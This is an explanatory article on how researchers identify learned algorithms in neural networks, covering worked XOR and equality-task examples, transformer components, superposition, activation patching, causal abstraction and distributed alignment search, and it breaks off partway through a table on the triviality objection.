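# Learned algorithms and weights in neural networks

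## Weights, activations and learned computation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies its input by stored numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. People normally set the weights by training the network, which means adjusting them automatically until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks with billions of weights.

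Nobody writes a trained network's weights by hand, so they come with no explanation of how the network works. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those mechanisms, and they often state their findings as algorithms. Sharkey and colleagues write that networks "learn parameters that implement neural algorithms". That phrase combines several ideas that a newcomer can easily confuse, and the quickest way to distinguish them is to work through a network small enough to compute by hand.

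### A network with two hidden units

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, compute it with two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which sit between the inputs and the output $y$:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
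$$y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - 2h_2)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. Take the input [1, 1]. The two sums are 2 and 1, both positive, so $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The other three inputs go the same way:

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [1, 0] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
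| [1, 1] | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights are the multipliers in the three equations (five 1s and a −2) and the added constants 0, −1 and 0, which are called biases. They are the same for every row. The activations are the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which change from row to row. The input-output function is the table without its two middle columns. Many other sets of weights define the same function, including the set produced by swapping the two hidden units.

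An algorithm describes how the network gets from the first column to the last, in terms that hold for all four rows. One candidate is to count the ones and subtract two if both inputs are on. On this reading, $h_1$ holds the count and $h_2$ flags whether both inputs are on. Other algorithms also compute XOR. For example, one checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then answers yes if only the first check succeeds. The two procedures agree on every input, so the truth table is not enough to determine which of them, if either, the network follows.

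Jurafsky and Martin stipulated their weights, and the table does not include a training procedure. Normally a program finds the weights by running the network on examples, measuring the error in the output, using backpropagation to work out how each weight affects the error, and changing every weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions the program stops and the weights stay fixed. People wrote this training algorithm and can read it, but it is different from the procedure that the finished network follows to compute XOR.

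Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, trace one source of the confusion to the way a few earlier authors applied the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme to machine learning. Marr distinguished the goal of an information-processing system from the representations and algorithm it uses, and both of these from the physical or software medium. The earlier authors treated the training loop as the algorithm, and Davies and Khakzar object that this doesn't explain what the trained network does. Knowing the training objective doesn't explain it either. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next piece of text, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that this objective reveals little about how the model makes the prediction. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained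 on modular addition (clock arithmetic), where a person might carry. The network learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

Deeper networks repeat the same pattern. Write $h^{(l)}$ for all the activations at layer $l$, with $h^{(0)}$ as the input. Then

$$h^{(l+1)} = f^{(l)}(h^{(l)})$$

where $f^{(l)}$ is the operation that the weights of that layer define. Training fixes the maps $f^{(l)}$, each new input produces its own sequence of states $h^{(l)}$, and the chain of maps from first to last is the input-output function. A learned algorithm is a claim about regularities in those states across many inputs.

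### The parts of a transformer

Current large language models are mostly transformers, a design that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The state $h^{(l)}$ is then a whole stack of vectors. Each vector starts out as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for its token, and every layer adds something to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for position $i$ in one line, here with $m$ for the MLP term:

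$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m$ is the output of its MLP block, which reads the vector after the heads have added to it. (Transformers also rescale the vector before each reading, which most explanations omit.) The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,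 split into direct contributions from each head, each MLP block and the original embedding.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of proportions over the current and earlier positions, mixes what it reads there in those proportions, and adds the result to the current stream. One pair of weight matrices determines where the head reads, and another determines what it copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that these two jobs are separable. Many papers call the proportions "attention weights", which is misleading because they change with every input and are therefore activations.

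An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It is a small feedforward network like the XOR example, but it typically has four times as many hidden units, or neurons, as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has two weight vectors. The first determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current stream, and the block adds the second to the stream in proportion to that response.

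Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a hypothetical example that needs both an attention head and an MLP neuron. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" by raising the score of "Prize". The neuron needs the head because an MLP block has no access to other positions. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real models are messier than this example.

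### Features, superposition and circuits

At the position of "Peace", that imaginary model represents a property of the input, namely that the previous word was "Nobel". Researchers call such a property a feature. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. "Feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

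A layer can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two features stored in a single number. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 0 or 1, and store only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that the first feature is on, and −1 means that the second is. A value of 0 normally means that neither is on. The code fails only when both are on, because that also gives 0. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs. A decoder built from ReLUs then recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers half the variance, however rare the features are. A feature that a simple linear test misses may therefore still be present in the layer.

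Elhage, Hume and colleagues found such arrangements in small networks they trained. When five features were rarely active, a network with a two-dimensional hidden layer placed them at the corners of a pentagon. When the features were common, it kept only the two most important. Overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like faint activity in others. It also makes the network harder to interpret, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated properties, and each variable of an algorithm may not have its own neuron.

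Reading a feature from the activations does not show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. At the highest, an account of the features predicts how the network will behave under changes that were not used to fit the account. Moving up the levels requires intervening on the network. Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known case in which researchers found a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge, across languages and in images. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

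A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that reproduces a given behaviour. In the "Nobel Peace" example, it consists of one head, one neuron and the paths that link them to the input and output. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) say the subset should be sparse and recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task, but concede that the circuit a researcher finds depends on the search method. A circuit is also only half of an explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this half the "where", meaning the part of the network that produces the behaviour, and the other half the "what", meaning the algorithm that part carries out.

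### Changing a state and watching the output

Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In the XOR network, setting $h_2$ to zero makes [1, 1] give 2 instead of 0 but leaves the other three inputs correct, so $h_2$ matters only when both inputs are on. Setting $h_1$ to zero makes the output always 0, which is wrong for [0, 1] and [1, 0]. Replacing $h_1$ with its average, which is 1, gives the right answer for those two inputs but the wrong one for [0, 0]. The inputs for which $h_1$ appears to matter therefore depend on the replacement value. Makou and colleagues warn that this choice can materially affect results in language models as well.

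An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, uses a replacement that the network itself computes on another input. It takes three runs. For XOR:

1. The clean run, on [0, 1], gives $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and output 1.
2. The run on another input, [1, 1], gives $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and output 0.
3. The patched run repeats one of these with a single state swapped in from the other.

The swap can go in either direction. Putting a state from the other run into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean state was necessary for the answer. Here, setting $h_1 = 2$ changes the output from 1 to 2, and setting $h_2 = 1$ changes it to 0, so both clean states were necessary. Putting a clean state into the other run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Neither state is sufficient by itself, since restoring $h_1$ alone gives 0 and restoring $h_2$ alone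 gives 2, while restoring both gives 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare this pattern to an AND gate, where noising reveals both inputs but denoising either one alone shows nothing. In an OR gate, denoising reveals both inputs but noising either one alone shows nothing, because the other can still carry the behaviour. Real transformers contain something like an OR gate. When researchers disable certain attention heads, "backup" heads that normally contribute little take over part of the job, and one study estimated that this compensates for about 70% of the loss. A noising or ablation experiment can therefore make an important head look minor.

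Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. In the "Nobel Peace" model, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because the neuron's clean value already contains the effect of the attention head, so an experimenter who stopped there would miss the head.

Patching is more controlled than ablation. Swapping states between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the kind of question, so any effect on the answer comes from components that process the landmark. For the same reason, the result applies only to the kind of contrast the experimenter chose. Patching will not detect a component that behaves identically on both prompts, even if the model cannot answer without it.

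### What an algorithm adds

Every network runs an algorithm in a trivial sense. Jurafsky and Martin write the forward pass as a short loop that, for each layer, multiplies the input by the weights, adds the biases and applies the nonlinear function. This loop is the same for any feedforward network, whatever the network has learned. Davies and Khakzar argue that the forward pass is the only algorithm one can identify without some interpretation of the network's states.

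"Count the ones and take two away if both are on" is a riskier claim, because it gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ meanings and implies what should happen when someone changes them. Researchers mean roughly this when they say that a network implements an algorithm. Suppose an experimenter takes $h_1$ from the run on [1, 1] and puts it into the run on [0, 1]. The output should be 2 under the counting procedure and 1 under the rival procedure ("at least one, and not both"). The network gives 2, which supports counting. Yet if the experimenter reads any positive number as "yes", the results of this swap and every other swap of the two hidden units also fit the rival. Méloux and colleagues met the same difficulty in small trained networks, where more than one algorithm got a perfect score on the field's causal tests.

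A network's weights determine its activations and output for every input. What more do we learn about the network by knowing that its weights implement a particular algorithm?

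## What counts as a learned algorithm

The weights determine every number the network will compute, but an algorithm can give a shorter description that holds for many inputs and predicts what will happen when someone changes a state inside the network. Researchers have not agreed on how to formalize this idea. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability has no shared definition of a "mechanistic description" and refers readers to work by Atticus Geiger and his collaborators, who take their definition from the theory of causation.

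Informally, a learned algorithm consists of intermediate variables and rules for computing later variables from earlier ones, where the same rules apply across a range of inputs. In the counting procedure for XOR, the variables are the number of ones and a flag for whether both inputs are on, and the last rule subtracts twice the flag from the count. The range matters because a list of steps can always be written to fit a single input. With only four inputs, a table of answers is as short as a rule, but for all pairs of ten-digit numbers, a rule for addition is far shorter than a table and also specifies answers for sums that nobody has tried. "Learned" means only that training, rather than a programmer, produced the weights that implement the rules.

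Marr asked what a system computes, what procedure it uses and what material carries out that procedure. A description of a learned algorithm answers the second question. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) discusses one of Marr's examples, bird flight, in which feathers are the material but studying only feathers will not explain how a bird stays in the air. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) asks the same three questions about language models, where the material is the network's weights and units. For the XOR network, the truth table answers the first question, the counting procedure is a candidate answer to the second, and the six multipliers and three biases answer the third. Marr called the study of the material the "implementation level", but in interpretability "implementation" usually means the relation between the material and the procedure.

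A claim that a network implements an algorithm always concerns some chosen level of detail, so the question of which procedure the network follows rarely has a single answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with the algorithms that train networks. "Stochastic gradient descent" names a broad method, Adam is a more specific version, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still.

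### An algorithm for comparing pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard treat an algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. They deliberately leave open exactly what counts as an algorithm, so automata, Turing machines, Python programs and pseudocode can all qualify. But they require that one can intervene on it, which means holding a variable at a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation run. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as variables and mechanisms defined by the weights, so asking whether the network implements the algorithm means comparing two causal models.

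The main example comes from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. For example, a pair of circles is like a pair of squares, and a circle and a square are like a star and a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not been shown to. Some psychologists took success as a sign of symbolic thought.

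With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$, and 0 otherwise.
- $B_2$ is 1 if $A_3 = A_4$, and 0 otherwise.
- $C$, the answer, is 1 ("same") if $B_1 = B_2$, and 0 ("different") otherwise.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also wrote out a network for the task by hand. Its first hidden layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$
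$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is positive, so their sum is the size of the gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Call this sum $a$, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair $b$. The second hidden layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$, $\text{ReLU}(b - a)$, $a$ and $b$. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

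$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|a - b| - 0.99(a + b)\big)$$

An output of 0 means "same" and a positive output means "different". With inputs of 0 and 1 there are only four cases:

| $a$ | $b$ | Gap between $a$ and $b$ | $0.99(a+b)$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | different |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | different |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | same |

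The original has a sign error. Its printed weights have +0.99 where the equation above has −0.99. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), where both pairs are mixed, the printed weights give 1.98, or "different", which is wrong. The fuller version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) confirms the minus sign, because its formula multiplies both terms by $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number, and then subtracts them.

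For inputs of 0 and 1, the subtraction is unnecessary because $|a - b|$ alone is 0 in exactly the right cases. It matters in the fuller version, which codes each shape as a pair of random numbers, so two mixed pairs can have gaps of different sizes. If $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, then $|a - b|$ is 1.5, which would wrongly mean "different". Subtracting 0.99 × 2.5 makes the total negative, and ReLU turns it into 0.

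### The condition for implementation

The network has eight hidden units and the algorithm has two intermediate variables, so a comparison needs a translation. Let $B_1$ correspond to the pair of units $h_1$ and $h_2$, with the value 1 when they are equal and 0 when they are not. Let $B_2$ correspond to $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way, and let $C$ be 1 when $y$ is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm under this translation if

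$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every change $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm. An interchange intervention shows what each term does. Take the base input (1, 1, 1, 0), and give $h_1$ and $h_2$ the values they have on the source input (0, 1, 0, 0).

| Term | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}$ | The low-level model, here the network | The equations for $h$ and $y$ |
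| $\mathcal{H}$ | The high-level model, here the algorithm | The rules for $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$ |
| $i$ | A change to the network | Input (1, 1, 1, 0), with $h_1$ held at 0 and $h_2$ at 1 |
| $\omega(i)$ | The matching change to the algorithm | Input (1, 1, 1, 0), with $B_1$ held at 0 |
| Run | The values of all variables once the computation has finished | See below |
| $\tau$ | The translation from network states to the algorithm's variables | $B_1 = 1$ if $h_1 = h_2$, and so on |

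Before the swap, the base input gives hidden values (0, 0, 1, 0) and an output of 0.01, "different". The source input gives (0, 1, 0, 0) and also "different". After the swap, the hidden values are (0, 1, 1, 0), so $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the output is 0, "same". In the algorithm, the base input gives $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$. Replacing $B_1$ with the source's value, 0, makes both variables 0, so $C$ becomes 1, also "same". Both sides of the equation give $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 1$, with the inputs unchanged. Because both original runs gave "different", the new answer cannot be a copy of the source's answer.

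One successful swap doesn't establish the condition, but this network is simple enough to check every swap. Everything after the first hidden layer depends on $h_1$ and $h_2$ only through their sum $a$, which is 0 when $B_1$ is 1 and 1 when $B_1$ is 0. The same holds for $b$ and $B_2$. Every possible swap therefore leads to one of the four rows in the table of cases, and in each row the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

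The condition does not cover changing $h_1$ without $h_2$, because no variable in the algorithm corresponds to half of the pair. The translation also covers only states that some input can produce. Suppose an experimenter forces $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 1, which no input does. The two units are equal, so the rule for $B_1$ would count the first pair as matching. If the second pair matches too, the algorithm gives "same", but the network has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ and outputs 0.02, "different". Geiger, Harding and Icard exclude such cases from this kind of abstraction. A network can therefore implement an algorithm and still behave quite differently from it in states that the network never reaches on its own or through swaps.

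By this standard, every network also implements itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the corresponding point about circuits and adds that such an interpretation isn't very useful. A useful algorithm leaves things out, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show three ways it can do so: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. In the equality network, the translation drops the second hidden layer, merges $h_1$ and $h_2$ into $B_1$, and treats the hidden values (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value of $B_1$. The algorithm therefore adds to the weights the information that these distinctions don't affect the answer, even after a swap.

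### Variables that are not neurons

In the equality network, $B_1$ takes up two units that have no other job. Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the usual situation with an even smaller network, which computes whether two inputs are both 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$$
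$$h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$
$$o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The answer is "yes" if $o$ is positive. (The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20°, rounded.) For the input (1, 1), the hidden values are 0.60 and 1.28, so $o$ is 0.08 and the answer is "yes". The other three inputs make $o$ negative.

One candidate algorithm has two variables, $V_1$ for the first input and $V_2$ for the second, and outputs "yes" when both are 1. In the proposed translation, $V_1$ corresponds to $h_1$ and $V_2$ to $h_2$. To test it, we take the base input (0, 1), where the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and replace $h_1$ with its value from the source input (1, 1), which is 0.60. The same replacement in the algorithm makes both variables 1, so it outputs "yes". The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs "no". The algorithm therefore fails under this translation, although the network gets every ordinary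 input right.

The fault is in the translation. Turning on the first input adds 0.94 to $h_1$ and 0.34 to $h_2$, so its value lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34) in activation space. The second input lies along (−0.34, 0.94), at right angles to the first. Swapping $h_1$ therefore changes only part of each variable. Rotating the axes by 20° lines them up with these two directions, and the new coordinates of the hidden state are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate then gives the network the hidden state for (1, 1), and it answers "yes" with no change to its weights. Axes that correspond to single neurons are only one way of describing the activations, and the definition of an algorithm doesn't require using them.

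Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation in two stages. First, one may re-describe the network's state in new coordinates without losing information. Then one groups the new coordinates into the algorithm's variables. The whole translation from activations to variables is called the alignment map. The definition is relative to a class of permitted re-descriptions, so whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm can depend on which class is chosen.

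They show how much with a circuit of their own. Its variable $D_1$ records whether the first pair of inputs matches, and $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No variable seems to record whether the second pair matches, but this can be recovered from $D_1$ and $D_2$, which are equal exactly when it does. On (1, 1, 1, 0), for example, $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, so the second pair doesn't match. If we take $D_1$ and whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$ as the coordinates, the circuit satisfies the condition for the algorithm that compares each pair separately, though changing $B_1$ alone requires changing $D_1$ and recomputing $D_2$.

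It seems odd to say that this circuit compares the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard are still inclined to count it as an implementation in a minimal sense, because the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every permitted change. They think it seems odd because a good explanation is also expected to predict behaviour on inputs nobody has examined. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also solve it with arrows, if the child can tell up from down. A translation that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect similar success on new inputs.

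Researchers mostly allow only rotations or other linear maps. Some limit is necessary, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any network implements any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. Linear maps also have some appeal because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily read anything stored along a direction. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not always hold. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, though they knew of no pretrained language model in which anyone had found a causal variable stored that way.

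### Distributed alignment search

For the network with two hidden units, the right rotation was obvious from the weights. For a trained network it usually isn't. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that looking at the weights of a network trained on the equality task gives no insight into whether it compares the pairs separately. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which finds a rotation by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The method goes as follows:

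1. Write down an algorithm, and choose a layer of the network and a number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the activations in that layer.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, rotate both states, and copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from the source to the base.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
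5. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compare the two answers.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

Steps 3 and 4 fit into one formula. If the rows of $R$ are the directions assigned to the variable, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the new state is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}})$$

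In the "both inputs are 1" network, the single row of $R$ for $V_1$ is (0.94, 0.34). The base state (−0.34, 0.94) has position 0 along this direction, and the source state (0.60, 1.28) has position 1. The formula therefore adds one unit of the direction to the base state, which gives the correct result, (0.60, 1.28).

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. With four possible bases and four possible sources, the small network allows 16 swaps of $V_1$. The correct rotation scores 16 out of 16. The translation that equates $V_1$ with $h_1$ fails only on the swap described above, so it scores 15 out of 16, or 94%, even though it mixes up the two variables.

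The score also needs a baseline. A "swap" that changed nothing would agree with the algorithm in 12 of the 16 cases, because in those cases the predicted answer is the same as the base answer. If the experimenter used only bases whose second input is 0, doing nothing would score 100%, since the answer is then "no" whatever happens to $V_1$. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which applies the framework to the language model Llama, therefore defines a match relative to a dataset of input pairs, so a result may not hold outside that dataset.

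Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried distributed alignment search on a feedforward network they had trained on the equality task. Each object was a random vector, and the network solved the task perfectly even for objects absent from its training data. In the first hidden layer, the method found a rotation under which the algorithm with both comparisons reached an accuracy of 1.00, where chance is about 0.50. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron assignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73, so an experimenter who looked only at neurons would have concluded that the network used a different algorithm.

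The same rotation method gave poor scores in later layers, at most 0.67 in the second and 0.53 in the third, presumably because the network has begun combining the two comparisons into an answer by then. The algorithm therefore matches the network at a particular layer, which has to be found along with $B_1$ and $B_2$.

A variable's contents can remain unclear even after a perfect score. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model that they used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm works out whether the first word implies the second, then reverses the result if it finds a "not". This algorithm also reached 1.00, in the ninth layer. But a second rotation could split the supposed variable for "the first word implies the second" into two parts, one for each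 word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The layer seems to have stored the two words without yet comparing them. In the trained equality network, trying to recover the first object from the variable for "the first pair matches" did no better than chance. That network had stored the relation itself, which is much better evidence that it had already compared the objects.

Because the method searches for a rotation that gives good results, it may find one by luck. To check this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which solved the equality task only half the time. The search could not raise the accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high score is therefore weaker evidence in a very wide layer.

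*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this worry also applies to trained language models. It examines two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one, and changing it should change the tens digit of the answer. The researchers couldn't find this variable with rotations, but they could with a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and swaps then changed the tens digit as predicted. However, removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Apparently, one direction distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one, another shifts the answer by ten, and the map linked them even though the model doesn't when it adds. Other parts of the model could have compensated for the removal, so the evidence is strong but not conclusive. Sutter, Yao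 and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under swaps is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient, even with linear maps or rotations.

### When the match is partial

Exact matches are rare outside small tasks, so most claims about learned algorithms are approximate. There is no single measure of approximation, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave three choices to the researcher: how to compare two results, how much weight to give each kind of intervention, and how to summarise the comparisons. One of their examples is a procedure that rounds numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. It turns 17 + 26 into 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 43, rounds down to 40. The procedure is off by ten whenever the last digits produce a carry, as 45 of the 100 possible pairs do. Different summaries of this result can give rather different impressions, since it is both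 an average error of 4.5 and an exact match 55% of the time.

Interchange intervention accuracy is similarly ambiguous. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an algorithm for which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly right or a completely misleading explanation. Suppose the network follows the algorithm exactly on 84% of inputs and does something unrelated on the rest, and a swap succeeds only when both of its inputs are among the 84%. The accuracy is then 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%. A network that follows a somewhat different procedure on every input could get the same score.

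Their experiment shows how such a score can arise. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third. If the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 7, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's should give 6 + 4 = 10. Other candidates begin with a different pair, keep all three numbers separate, or store only the total. The three numbers were separately available up to layer 4, and only the total was available by layer 11. Between those layers, every informative candidate was only partly accurate. Adding the first two numbers scored higher than the other pairings, probably because the model reads from left to right and has access to the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second.

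The candidate that stores only the total was perfectly accurate in every layer. It predicts that a swap will produce the source's answer, but it does not specify how the model reached that answer. An algorithm with little content can therefore easily achieve high accuracy. Pîslar and colleagues measure content as the share of inputs for which an algorithm specifies something about the intermediate steps, and they look for the largest share at a given accuracy. They also allow different algorithms for different inputs. On a task with 64 logical expressions, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs when every swap had to succeed, while two combinations of algorithms covered 75% and 88%. When the researchers required an accuracy of only 0.8, every candidate covered all the inputs, so that threshold could not distinguish between them.

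A partial match may also mean that the network follows the algorithm but makes mistakes. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that fits the equality algorithm except on one mixed pair, which puts it into the state that normally goes with matching pairs and leads to a wrong answer. Strictly speaking, the network implements a different algorithm with an exception built in. But it may be more illuminating to say that the network compares pairs and misrepresents this one as matching. This simpler description explains the error, and it may predict new cases better than a version with exceptions. Choosing it means accepting a less accurate account of the network in return for a more useful one, and the accuracy score alone cannot justify that choice.

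## Whether a network really runs the algorithm attributed to it

Every claim that a network implements an algorithm depends on a mapping between the two, which researchers choose. If they can choose any mapping, a successful match may reflect their ingenuity and tell us little about the network. Philosophers encountered this problem long before language models existed, when they asked what it takes for a brain or any other physical system to carry out a computation.

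### The triviality objection

Geiger, Harding and Icard trace an early answer to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the 1960s he proposed that a system carries out a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states makes the transitions match. Putnam later turned against this account, and John Searle attacked it too. Searle's example was a wall. With so many molecules in motion, some pattern of movement in the wall must match the structure of the word processor WordStar. The objection goes roughly as follows:

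1. A system implements a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states makes the two sequences match.
2. The mapping may group physical states in any way at all.
3. Almost every physical system passes through a series of different states.
4. One can therefore label each of these states with whatever state the computation has reached at that moment.
5. So almost every system implements almost every computation, and it is no discovery that a particular system implements a particular one.

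A machine goes through the states A, B, A, B while a cup of tea cools from 80 degrees to 79, 78 and 77. If A means "80 or 78 degrees" and B means "79 or 77 degrees", the tea implements the machine. If the machine had gone A, A, B, B, the tea would still implement it, with A meaning "80 or 79 degrees" and B meaning "78 or 77 degrees".

David Chalmers, another philosopher, replied that the first premise sets too weak a condition. If the machine also had a button that stopped it from changing state, the tea could implement it only if some part of the tea corresponded to the button and pressing that part at 80 degrees kept the tea in state A. The labels cover only what the tea actually did. Chalmers required the system to have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them, even in circumstances that never arose.

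Interchange interventions test this kind of counterfactual directly, and causal abstraction is defined so that each variable has its own part of the network's state. A network that passes these tests therefore seems to meet Chalmers's conditions. But under this definition researchers can also re-describe the state before dividing it into parts, which restores much of the freedom in the second premise.

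### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on the re-description, any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five assumptions:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | How plausible it is |
|---|---|---|
| One can put all the inputs in a list, possibly an endless one | There are then enough real numbers to give every input its own code | True of text and digital images |
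| No two inputs produce the same state in any layer | The state then identifies the input | Practically certain for a transformer with random weights and exact arithmetic |
| In every layer, each possible answer has some state that produces it | A swap can then lead to any answer | Usually true of language models, with some exceptions |
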